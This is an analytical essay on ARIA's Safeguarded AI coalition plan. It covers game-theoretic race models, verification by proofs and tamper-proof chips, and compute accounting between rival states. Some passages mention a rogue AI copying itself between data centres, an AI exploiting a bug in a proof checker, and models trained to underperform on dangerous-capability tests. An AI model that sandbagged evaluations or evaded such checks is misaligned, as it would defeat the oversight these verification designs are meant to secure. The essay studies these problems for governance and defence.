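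In a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple describes how cooperation might start. Researchers would attend one another's workshops, make extended visits and form joint working groups, and the British institution would share what partners needed to make their systems compatible and jointly safe. He was particularly interested in "ATAS-exempt countries". ATAS, the British scheme for vetting foreign nationals who want to do research in certain sensitive fields, exempts citizens of the United States, Japan and the European Union, among others, but not of China. A funding agency has good reasons to start with allies, but a coalition that begins this way would have to bring in its most important rival later, after the founders had set its habits and technical standards.

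The thesis also provides for a "sociotechnical gate". Diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, then make "go/no-go decisions" about each new deployment, release or publication. The stakeholder groups and the institution's board would both have a say over the same releases, and the thesis does not explain what would happen if they disagreed. In the revised version, Dalrymple moved work on the gate from the machine learning area to the open part of the programme, where academic groups would study it. The description still gave stakeholders the power to decide on deployments.

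Dalrymple's call for proposals of October 2024 offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, with another £1 million to follow for studies of the effects on society. Together, these sums were about 7% of the programme's budget. One possible result was a set of decision-making procedures that the machine learning institution could adopt in its bylaws. The gate was therefore a design for a check on the institution, and the institution's own rules would have determined how much force it had. ARIA also invited the teams to "red-team" the governance plans of applicants to run the institution, which would have usefully tested whether the board could resist pressure.

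Kolly and Segerie had asked several of the same questions that appear in the call. ARIA wanted methods for public deliberation, bargaining formulas for goals that nobody can reconcile, and ways to make organisations take account of the harm they might do to others. It also wanted ways to draw a "societal risk curve", which shows how often a society will accept accidents of different sizes. People might, for instance, tolerate an accident that kills ten once in a century, but one that kills ten thousand only once in a million years. Such a curve would help set the limit *p* in a specification. Two countries with different curves would still have to bargain over which to use.

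Dalrymple's programme chose six teams to fund, each working on a different part of the problem. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick proposed to combine people's safety preferences using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation took on deliberation about specifications, and Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations took on governance models for organisations doing advanced AI research. A team from the University of Birmingham and the CISPA research centre in Germany is studying how to verify an AI's safety while preserving privacy, which could matter to states that will not show one another their systems. The other two projects concern AI that follows the law and better formal models of society. Social choice theory usually takes the list of voters as given, though, and for a world coalition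 that list is the most disputed part.

ARIA made governance part of the competition to run the institution. Before the competition opened, ARIA told potential applicants it would want to see their mission statement, governance mechanisms and economic model as well as their research plans. In the first call, ARIA (2025) said it would judge applicants on "top-tier governance and security practices" as well as on their ability to do the research. The host could be a new team, or a non-profit set up by an existing organisation. The deadline for the second call was 1 October 2025. ARIA stopped the selection weeks later, so nobody has tested whether such a board would work.

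### The case for building from below

Some supporters of the Open Agency Architecture think a central coalition is the wrong way to build it. The Gaia Network, proposed in late 2023, would instead consist of many local models that different people own and run, connected by a common protocol much as websites are. A farm, a hospital or a city would keep a model of its own affairs, compare predictions with its neighbours and adopt whichever models had forecast best. Rival models of the same subject could exist side by side, so no committee would have to approve a single description of the world.

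Their main criticism of Dalrymple's plan is institutional. They found it unclear who would train and control the policies that carry out the central plan, what legal status those policies would have, and whether firms would still make their own decisions or the whole economy would be planned. They also doubted that scientific collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could grow a thousandfold without breaking down. Their own network could spread through existing businesses and regulators, because each user would benefit from better predictions before the rest of the world had joined.

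This would make it harder for any one group to control the world model, and membership would be less of a problem because anybody could join. But the network gives up strict proofs, at least at first, and has no obvious way to stop a company that stays outside and builds a dangerous system. The designers argue that a rogue AI would have fewer places to hide if much of the economy ran through transparent models, but this depends on very wide adoption. Their evidence was a prototype for land use and agriculture, tried with conservation projects in Colombia, which they had not yet turned into a product for lack of money. The prototype suggests that local models can be useful to the people who keep them, but it provides little evidence about whether such a network could contain a hostile AI.

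### Could the coalition become the dominant power?

A proof certificate works equally well for any specification. If a government asks for a system that keeps it in office and harms nobody physically, a checker can confirm that the system does that. Dalrymple warns in his thesis that a recipe for AI that certifiably follows "arbitrary specifications" might leave out some of the people it affects. Turan and colleagues fear that humanity could solve the technical problem in a way that empowers malicious actors or "dysfunctional power structures", and end up in a dystopia from which it cannot recover.

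People outside the coalition would be the most exposed. Before deployment, a country that stays out can still threaten to race. It loses that threat once the coalition's system can prevent others from building unverified AI. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the coalition would now get 0.80 without the outsider's cooperation, while the outsider would get 0.05. If the outsider asks to join, Nash bargaining gives it 0.125 and the coalition 0.875. Two equal racers would have received 0.50 each had they bargained earlier. The prospect of worse terms later might persuade hesitant countries to join early, but it could also frighten a rival into acting before the system is ready.

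The standard for the British board would not have prevented this, because a board can conclude that the expected benefits to humanity exceed the risks even if most of the benefits go to a few countries. The bargaining solver treats each stakeholder separately, but it protects only those on its list, and only to the extent that their disagreement points allow.

Ordinary members might have reason to worry too, since whoever operates the system can probably see more of it than they can, and may also control the computers it runs on. A time limit would help, because the members would have to agree again before the system could continue. But the system would already have changed the world by then, and a member whose industries or defences had come to depend on the system could hardly refuse to renew the agreement.

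A safeguard that Kolly and Segerie describe could be adapted to stop the operators from acting alone. They suggest deploying several policies that must agree before anything happens, as aircraft use three computers in case one fails. They had reliability in mind, but if different members trained and controlled the policies, each member would have a veto. Getting every member's consent takes time, however, and a rogue AI copying itself between data centres might spread faster than twenty governments can respond. The founders could allow the system to act at once in a short list of emergencies and require consent for everything else. They would then have to agree on what counts as an emergency and who can declare one.

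## Why does ARIA's thesis expect rivals to join rather than race?

A bargaining formula is useful only if the parties would rather bargain than race. Dalrymple expects rivals to prefer bargaining because of a small game-theoretic model in Appendix B of the 2024 thesis. Its two players, which could be states or companies, each choose once between a safe path and a mainstream path. A player on the safe path uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period is over. The mainstream path has no such limit.

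Dalrymple hoped for a scientific consensus that verified AI could provide an adequate defence in under 15 years. The model adds an economic condition, that the safe path would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. If scientists agreed on both points, he argued, there would be a "new, cooperative Nash equilibrium" among the major players, meaning a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

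### How the model works

The players are equal. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of finishing first. Dalrymple measures every result on a scale where an accident is worth 0 and winning a mainstream race without an accident is worth 1. After an accident everybody gets 0, whoever won. He then chooses these values:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident if a safe design wins | 0.6% |
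| Chance of an accident if a mainstream design wins | 50% |
| Chance that a lone player on the safe path finishes first | 5% |
| What the loser of a mainstream race keeps, if there is no accident | 10% of the winner's value |
| What the loser of a safe race keeps, if there is no accident | at least 99% of the winner's value |

Safety also costs money, because a player on the safe path earns less until the acute risk period ends. If that takes *T* years, the player earns only a fraction α0 of what unconstrained AI would earn during those years, and the full amount afterwards. Each year of delay multiplies the value of earnings by γ, which Dalrymple sets at 1/1.0533, using the 5.33% interest rate at which American banks were then lending to one another.

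Of all the discounted value that unconstrained AI would ever produce, a share 1 − γ^T falls within the first *T* years and a share γ^T falls after them. The safe path keeps a fraction α0 of the first share and all of the second, so the fraction of value it keeps overall is

α = α0(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

For a successful programme, Dalrymple assumes that *T* is 10 years and α0 is 16.9%. Then γ^T is about 0.595, and α is about 0.66 (0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595).

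Each player's expected result follows from these numbers:

- If both choose the safe path, each gets 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) ≈ 0.66.
- A player on the safe path whose rival chooses the mainstream one gets 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08.
- That rival gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51.
- If both choose the mainstream path, each gets 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.28.

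| A player's own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

These match Dalrymple's figures. Each player does better by matching its rival, getting 0.66 rather than 0.51 if the rival takes the safe path and 0.28 rather than 0.08 if the rival races. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both take the safe path and one in which both race, and both players prefer the first.

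Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, so each side gains by breaking an agreement and someone has to enforce it. In a stag hunt, an agreement can last without enforcement as long as each side expects the other to keep it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on races to build superintelligence, calls this situation a "trust dilemma" and likewise argues that if racing is dangerous enough, self-interested states have reason to cooperate even if they don't care about humanity as a whole.

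### What the programme was supposed to change

Dalrymple thought that the players in 2024 saw themselves in a deadlock rather than a stag hunt, meaning that neither side would want the agreement even if it could be sure the other would cooperate. In his diagram of the model, current opinion is that safe AI would take 30 years of research and earn 3% of what unconstrained AI would. Under his formulas, α would then be about 0.23, and two players on the safe path would get 0.23 each, less than the 0.28 they could expect from racing.

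A successful programme was supposed to move opinion to 13 years and 6%. He expected the reality to be better, at 10 years and 16.9%. Both points lie in the stag hunt region, but the players would act on their beliefs, which would put them only just inside it. At 13 years and 6%, joint safety would be worth 0.53 to each player, and racing alone would be worth 0.50.

Almost all of that movement comes from the number of years. If opinion moved from 30 years to 13 and earnings stayed at 3%, the game would already be a stag hunt, but if earnings doubled to 6% and the years stayed at 30, it would still be a deadlock. This is a problem for the programme because its main product was to be a demonstration in one narrow domain. A verified grid controller that beats existing practice is good evidence of what safe AI can earn, but much weaker evidence of how long the world would need to build defences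 against rogue AI.

The two headline conditions are also rounded. With earnings of exactly 5%, the longest safe period that keeps the game a stag hunt is about 14 years, and a period of 15 years requires earnings of about 8.6%. With no earnings at all, the limit is still about 13 years, so the economic dividend in the claim extends it by only about one year.

### How much danger must the players believe in?

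The calculations that test the model, here and below, are new. They use Dalrymple's formulas and change only the values named.

The most important value is the 50% chance of an accident on the mainstream path. He offers no evidence for it and describes it as "minimally confident". In a footnote, he rejects the common argument that two outcomes deserve equal probability when nothing distinguishes them, because an accident and a success are plainly not interchangeable. He instead chooses the estimate that would be least wrong in the worst case. If the estimate is *q* and the right probability is *r*, the error is the distance between them, and only *q* = 50% guarantees an error of at most one half. The argument is sound, but it would give the same answer for any event with two outcomes, including the collapse of a well-built bridge. It lets him proceed without information, but governments and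 companies deciding whether to give up a large part of AI's value will have their own views about the chance of an accident.

Let *q* stand for the probability of an accident that a player expects if a mainstream design wins. Two players on the safe path get about 0.989α each. A player that races alone gets 0.95(1 − *q*), plus about 0.049α for the rare case in which its careful rival wins and shares. Cooperation is therefore stable only if

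α ≥ 1.01 × (1 − *q*)

The fraction of value that survives the delay, α, must be slightly larger than the chance of surviving the race. If α is 0.66, the risk from racing, *q*, must be above about 34%. A player that thinks the risk is lower would do better to race, even if it were certain that the other side would hold back.

The formula also gives the longest safe period that players will tolerate, if safe AI earns 16.9% in the meantime:

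| Believed chance of an accident on the mainstream path | Longest safe period |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17 years |
| 25% | 6.6 years |
| 15% | 3.6 years |
| 10% | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 0.9 years |

The lower rows are not extreme opinions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, sets the risk of a catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. The preprint also notes that median forecasts of extinction itself are often near 5%. By the logic of Appendix B, a typical researcher in such a survey might think the danger appalling and still want to race if the alternative took ten years.

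A lower discount rate makes cooperation much easier. At 1% a year, α rises to about 0.92 and the required *q* falls to about 9%. Dalrymple uses this rate in a second diagram. As the believed risk rises, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and finally to a game without conflict, in which a player prefers the safe path even if its rival races. He calls 1% a "distant future" rate and chose 5.33% for the main case to reflect how investors of large sums value time. An AI company with investors to repay may be closer to 5.33%, and a government planning for its citizens' grandchildren closer to 1%, so the two could agree completely about the danger and still disagree about racing.

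The model also assumes that AI would earn the same amount every year forever. If its earnings grew by 4% a year, a larger share of the value would come after the tenth year, and the required *q* would fall from 34% to about 11%. Growth is at least as plausible as a constant return, so in this respect the main case overstates the *q* that cooperation requires.

The definition of α also assigns the same value, 0, to an accident and to never gaining anything from AI. But a country without superhuman AI would carry on roughly as it does now, whereas the worst accidents would leave nobody alive. Suppose that life without any gains from AI is worth half as much as winning the race. The safe path is then worth about 0.83 instead of 0.66, and a believed accident risk of 18% is enough to make it the better choice. Roussel and colleagues address the same problem by treating the harm from an uncontrolled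 AI as a separate quantity that may exceed everything a state could gain by winning.

A player will probably choose among these corrections according to how bad it thinks an accident would be. The original scale may be about right for a player that expects an expensive industrial disaster, but the model exaggerates how attractive racing is to one that expects extinction.

### How sure must each side be of the other?

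Even when both players believe in a 50% risk, the existence of a good equilibrium does not mean that they will reach it. If both choose safe, each does better than it would by racing alone, by 0.66 − 0.51, or about 0.15. If a player chooses safe and the rival races, it does worse than it would by racing too, by 0.28 − 0.08, or about 0.19 before rounding. So a player should choose the safe path only if its confidence *p* that the other will do the same is at least

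*p* = 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.148) ≈ 57%

A player with no idea what its rival will do, and who therefore puts the chances of it racing at 50%, should race. Game theorists call racing "risk-dominant" in this case. At the point representing opinion after a successful programme (13 years and 6%), joint safety has such a small advantage that each side would need to be about 87% sure the other will choose safety too. The players would also have to put the risk of a mainstream accident above 47%.

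Much of this caution comes from the assumption that the loser of a mainstream race keeps only a tenth of the value. Under that assumption, a player that is careful alone does very badly, though the assumption doesn't affect whether joint safety is stable. If the loser kept half, 41% confidence would be enough. Racing stops being the less risky choice once the loser keeps more than about 30%. Reassuring a rival that defeat would be bearable may therefore help an agreement as much as persuading it that AI is dangerous.

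If one side is more likely to win a race, it is harder to recruit. The weaker side expects to lose, so it gives up little by not racing. Suppose the stronger side would win a mainstream race 80% of the time. Its expected payoff from that race is 0.41, and the weaker side's is 0.14. To join, the stronger side now needs to be about 69% sure that the other will hold back, while the weaker side needs to be only 29% sure.

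Roussel and colleagues found the opposite pattern in part of their model. In what they call "subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the follower races because this is its only chance to overtake. The disagreement depends on how much safety slows a developer down. In Dalrymple's model, a lone safe player finishes first only 5% of the time, however large its lead. If a leader could stay on the safe path and still win 40% of the time, it would need only about 44% confidence instead of 69%. The follower would need more than before, about 39%, because it could race knowing that a safe winner would share with it if it lost. A coalition led by the strongest developer is therefore much more plausible if verification delays that developer by months rather than years.

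The number of players also matters. If a player needs four independent partners and a single refusal is as bad as a rival racing, each partner must be about 87% likely to join for the chance that all four join to reach about 57%. With nine partners, each must be about 94% likely to join. One government's decision to join encourages others, so partners are seldom fully independent, and a coalition might manage without its smallest members. Still, a treaty that takes effect only when everyone has signed requires much more trust than joining does in the two-player model.

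Cooperation is harder still when the players are unsure of each other's beliefs. Dalrymple gives both players the same parameters, and each knows that the other shares them. Suppose instead that A puts the risk at 50% but thinks there is an even chance that B puts it at 10%. A knows that B would race if it thought the risk was that low. A can therefore be at most 50% confident that B will hold back, so A races too, even though it fears the outcome and B may fear it just as much. Private warnings about AI risk would not help them. Each would have to show its concern by taking a step, such as closing data centres, that a state secretly wanting to race would lose too much by imitating.

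### If racing makes accidents likelier

Dalrymple fixes the accident probability at 50% for a mainstream design, regardless of competition from rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models the probability as a result of the race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* measures enmity, so the loser's 10% in Appendix B corresponds to an enmity of 0.9.

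Take the case in which no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, it takes on an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety, if the formula gives a number above 1. With two teams, complete enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. This happens to be the figure in Appendix B, but here it is a consequence of competition. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity it is zero.

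Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can be harmful. If the two fiercely hostile teams know each other's capabilities exactly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. A coalition whose members open their laboratories to one another would face this risk if the agreement later broke down.

The result in Appendix B depends on what happens when one player races alone. In the version of the older model where capabilities are public, a team with a large enough lead takes every precaution, since nobody can catch it. A mainstream developer whose only rival has chosen the slow, verified path would be in much the same position, so each side's restraint would make it safer for the other to cheat. Suppose the developer could use the extra time to reduce its accident risk from 50% to 20%. Racing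 alone would then be worth 0.79, more than the 0.66 from joint safety, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Any accident risk below 34% has this effect.

On the other hand, two developers who are neck and neck may run a risk above 50%. If it were 67%, a mutual race would be worth only 0.18 to each, and the confidence each side needs would fall from 57% to 41%. But this helps only if cooperation is stable in the first place. It isn't stable if a lone racer has time to be careful, because each side would then race even if it were certain the other would cooperate.

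The argument depends on why mainstream AI is dangerous. If developers cause accidents mainly by hurrying, a lone racer is fairly safe and the temptation to race is strong. If the usual methods fail even when developers apply them patiently, a lone racer's risk may be no lower than 50%, and the argument in Appendix B still holds. Dalrymple clearly leaned towards the second view, which was partly why he wanted proofs.

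### If the winner does not share

Joint safety is attractive in the model partly because the loser gets almost as much as the winner. Dalrymple sets the loser's share at 99% of the winner's, but with his other values unchanged, cooperation remains stable as long as that share is about 49% or more. Below that, each player would rather risk the mainstream path alone.

This condition is easier to meet, though a bargain between unequal parties might still not meet it. In the earlier Nash bargaining example, the weaker party received 0.325 and the stronger one 0.675, so the weaker party's share was 48% of the stronger's. If players expected a split like that and did not know which share they would get, they would be slightly better off racing.

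States can also keep competing within an agreement to be safe. In the three cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that loses safely keeps either nothing or 30% of the winner's value. This probably helps explain why they find a region near equality of strength in which racing is the only stable outcome, even when both states know that the race may end in ruin. Their results still include a stag hunt, which they call the "trust" world, but it requires states to see catastrophe as more harmful than they may now. They describe the room for a moratorium as limited today, though growing.

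The agreement would therefore have to include the sharing rule from the start. A state that agreed to safe methods but left the division of the benefits for later would be in the game Roussel and colleagues describe rather than Dalrymple's.

### What the model leaves out

Appendix B is meant to be the simplest possible model, and its omissions do not all favour the same side.

The players choose once, whereas a real safe period would last a decade and give them many chances to reconsider. This mostly makes cooperation easier, because a careful player who notices early that its rival is racing can abandon the safe path before the race is lost. If such a late starter would still win 30% of the time, its result when the rival defects rises from 0.08 to 0.19, the defector's falls from 0.51 to 0.37, and the confidence each side needs at the outset drops from 57% to about 24%. An agreement should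 also become easier to keep as the end of the safe period approaches. With three years left, a believed risk of about 13% is enough to make waiting worthwhile. The first years are the hardest, and every announcement that the defences will take longer than planned makes waiting less attractive.

Side payments, which the model leaves out, would also help, because a more worried player could compensate a less worried one. Suppose A puts the risk at 50% and B puts it at 25%. B expects 0.75 from racing alone and 0.66 from joint safety, so it needs about 0.09 to stay. A can pay this and keep 0.57, which is more than it would expect from any kind of race. The payment could be chips, investment or access to the coalition's discoveries. But B might play down its fears to get a larger payment.

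Sanctions, like payments, make defection less attractive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes a table of estimated values for two nations in which threats of retaliation, together with limited verification, raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. This puts it above racing alone and turns the contest into a stag hunt. The paper also warns that deterrence could create so much hostility that cooperation becomes impossible. *The Manhattan Trap* raises a more basic doubt about whether any realistic commitment can change the order of a state's preferences when it believes its survival is at stake. According to Appendix B, the penalty for a state that believes in a 25% risk would have to be worth 9% of winning the race for superhuman AI, which is far more than a tariff on its exports.

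Domestic politics probably makes cooperation harder. The model treats a state as one person with a steady view of the future, but a minister who expects to leave office in a few years has to accept the delay and may see none of its benefits. If this made a government act as though it discounted the future at 15% a year, it would accept a ten-year safe period only if it put the risk at about 63% or higher. A new government may also abandon its predecessor's commitment. A 57% chance that a rival keeps its word for ten years corresponds to a chance of about 5% or 6% that it breaks its word in any one year, and several democracies change government more often than that. Voters who fear AI could make cooperation easier by punishing a government that abandons the safe path.

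A state may also sign an agreement that its laboratories do not want. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing exercises about the development of advanced AI. Races sometimes began between companies alone, especially when governments gave them broad freedom and ignored the risks. In most games, though, states raced through companies they supported. A race between two American firms could lead both to neglect safety even without a foreign rival. Because people made these choices in a game, the results are better evidence that such races can happen than of how often they will.

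A country with three leading laboratories might then count as three players, each with impatient investors and its own view of the danger. More parties would have to hold back, and each would need more trust in the others. A government that can license data centres or halt training runs could reduce the number of players again by deciding for all its companies. The two-player model therefore fits best where governments already control their AI industries, and each government would have to believe that the other has that control.

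Finally, Appendix B leaves out the possibility of cheating, since a player either follows the safe path or does not. This would matter little if everyone put the risk at 50%, because a secret racer would then get 0.51, less than the 0.66 an honest partner gets. But a government that puts the risk at 10% would expect 0.89 from racing secretly while its partner keeps its promise. Its best plan would be to join the coalition, publicly support the safe path and secretly build a mainstream system.

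## Can proofs take the place of trust between rivals?

A secret project like this is only worth starting if the other members are unlikely to discover it. Dalrymple hoped members could check one another's AI systems mathematically. The 2024 thesis describes the open modelling language and proof checker as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism". Each party would verify certificates from the others' AI systems to confirm that those systems comply with internationally agreed norms.

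He gives the mechanism one sentence and a footnote. In the footnote, he suggests that parties who distrust each other might use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### One exchange between two states

Suppose, as an illustration, that A and B are rival states whose electricity grids share an undersea cable. A wants a superhuman AI controller to run its grid, and B worries that the controller could black out B's cities. The exchange might go like this:

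1. A and B agree on a world model of the two grids and on a specification, say that the controller has at most a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a blackout in B. B's engineers have to audit the model, so A must disclose how its grid works.
2. A trains the controller in secret and finds a certificate for it. A then sends B a fingerprint of the controller, a short number computed from the network's weights. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, but B cannot work backwards from it to the weights.
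3. A sends B a zero-knowledge proof that A has a controller with this fingerprint, along with a certificate that the open checker accepts for the agreed model and specification.
4. B verifies the proof on its own computers, using software that its own programmers have inspected.

B now knows that A has a controller that meets the specification within the model, but nothing about the controller's design. A has still given its rival a detailed description of its grid, and learns nothing about B's AI until B sends a proof in return.

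A textbook example shows how A can convince B without revealing the certificate. A claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In each round, A swaps the three colours around at random and covers every country. B picks a border, A uncovers the countries on either side, and B checks that their colours differ. B sees only two different, newly shuffled colours each time, so B learns nothing about the solution. But if A is bluffing, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, a bluff has at most a 99% chance of surviving one round and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

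Cryptographers can translate a proof checker's work into a puzzle of this kind, and newer methods reduce the conversation to a single message. Dalrymple describes the computation required as "substantial but declining" and gives no figure. It should increase with the controller's size, since the statement covers every weight in the controller.

B needs to know four things before it can relax, and the certificate helps much more with some than with others:

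| What B needs to know | What the certificate contributes | What else B needs |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid | Almost everything | Confidence in the checker and the cryptography |
| The proof concerns the system A is running | A fingerprint to compare | Hardware that both sides trust, or inspectors |
| The model and specification are acceptable | A precise text to discuss | Negotiation, and facts about A's grid |
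| A has no unproved system elsewhere | Nothing | Monitoring of chips, data centres and people |

The validity of the proof is the strongest part of the scheme, but even that is not quite certain. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann notes that stored theorems are guaranteed true only if the checker and its axioms are sound. A powerful AI searching for certificates might instead find a bug in the checker, and a state that discovered such a bug might keep quiet about it. B can reduce this risk by writing its own checker, which is feasible because the checker is small.

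### Tying the proof to a machine

A could prove that one controller is safe and then run another. Ammann recognises this problem and writes that anyone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. She thinks existing work on zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware and supply chains could help but still needs adapting. In 2024 Dalrymple had listed a partial solution as a stretch goal. It was a tool that would turn a verified network into a program, with high assurance that the program computes exactly the function the proof describes. This would prevent translation errors, but A could still choose not to run the program.

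ARIA commissioned three reports on a possible hardware solution. Ammann and Dalrymple both co-wrote the first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor has access to the data and instructions that pass in and out, and signs statements about them with a secret key. If anybody tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the key and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

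In the grid example, the guarantee processor could sign a statement that the controller with the agreed fingerprint is running on A's chip. B would then know what the chip is computing but not whether it is controlling the grid. Petrie and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for military drones. They consider it very hard to ensure that nobody swaps the chip for an unrestricted one when a conflict begins.

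B also has to trust the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Its preferred solution is for rival experts to design the enclosure together and justify every choice, so that a hidden weakness would be hard to explain. If the two sides cannot work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the outputs differed. Each side could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. The report gives a rise from 5% to 10% as an example of the added overhead, but this is not an estimate from a working design.

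Aarne and Petrie expect the guarantee processor's logic and software to be relatively easy to verify, unlike the physical enclosure. Ammann lists processors and firmware among the possible applications of ARIA's tools. Rivals may therefore find the tools more useful for checking their inspection equipment than for proving facts about each other's grids.

The factories would need inspectors too. Aarne and Petrie suggest random testing of about one finished device in a thousand, including detailed imaging of some of the chips. If someone slips *n* compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

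1 − 0.999^*n*

Sampling has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 1% chance if there are ten, and a thief may need just one to extract a powerful model. Sampling is therefore a better defence against a large secret training project than against theft, so the report adds cameras, on-site staff from rival blocs and random allocation of devices to customers.

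Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious. To replace trust in institutions, the chips would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves, without reporting to any authority, and no government would need to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also limit future rules, so that nobody could later turn the chips into a surveillance system. The 2025 report concludes that important parts of this are probably infeasible, at least at first, because nobody could justify that much trust in a device before it had been widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of who has the chips, so an institution would still have to oversee them.

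The authors are confident that some version of the device is feasible but expect development to take several years. As of April 2025, the security features on Nvidia's chips could not yet cover work spread across several chips, though the company had suggested that its next generation would. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes ways to retrofit existing machines and to use the network card as the guarantee processor. Until something better is ready, states could use seals, sensors and cameras, which are cheaper but easier to defeat.

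### Agreeing on the model

A knows its own grid much better than B does, so it could deliberately leave a weakness out of the model and mislead B with a valid certificate. B may suspect such an omission even if A has been honest. Joint design could help here as it does with hardware, because A's engineers would have to explain each simplification to people looking for a trick.

B could also insist on adding its own models. The specification for the grid requires the controller to be safe under every model in the set *M*, so if *M* included both countries' models, B would not have to believe A's account of the grid. But each additional model makes a suitable controller harder to find, and B could block the project by adding implausible ones. The checker cannot determine which models belong in *M*, so A and B would need to negotiate that.

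Zero-knowledge proofs do not remove this difficulty. They can hide the controller, since B does not need to judge its design, but B must still judge the model. If A hides part of the model, B must accept facts it cannot examine. The proof also starts from measurements, such as the condition of the power lines, so B must either trust A's sensors or install its own. Proofs about software depend on fewer such facts, so cybersecurity, Ammann's first application, is a better candidate for use between states than the grid.

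The norms that matter most for preventing catastrophe are harder to write down than a limit on blackouts. Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet define many of the safety properties of frontier AI precisely enough for a chip to check them automatically when an adversary is trying to defeat the check. Intent is also a problem, because a model that searches for software weaknesses performs much the same computation whether its owner plans to repair or exploit them.

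States could agree on tests instead, and the hardware could confirm the score without revealing the model. However, a developer can train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues regard this as a very difficult open problem, especially if the developer's methods must stay private. Aarne and Petrie suggest a cruder rule that requires each party to devote a certain amount of computing power to supervising every model it deploys. A foreign government could check this fairly easily, but the check would not show whether the supervision worked.

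### Systems that nobody has declared

However good A's certificate is, A could have another AI in another building, so B also needs evidence that no such AI exists. Petrie and colleagues propose "compute accounting", in which A's guarantee processors issue signed receipts for all the work they do. If the receipts add up to the full capacity of A's data centres and none is for a forbidden training run, those data centres had no time left for one.

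The accounts would have to be very complete. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a data centre with 100,000 of them could do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. One per cent of that is 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team would allow for a training run.

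*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence rather than rely on proofs, but its verification measures could also support an agreement based on proofs. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

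A secret site could still be small. About 320 H100s, which would fit in some 40 servers and cost roughly $10 million at that price, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. A run a thousand times larger would need about 320,000 chips to finish in the same time, and those would be much harder to hide. If states set a lower limit, they have to find smaller sites. But a high limit becomes more dangerous every year, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation.

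Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on AI algorithms. Aarne and Petrie are less worried, arguing that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest developers are likely to stay ahead and can build defences against the rest. Their argument is less reassuring for Dalrymple's coalition, because its members would use superhuman AI only inside verified systems. A cheat with fewer chips but no such restriction might overtake them.

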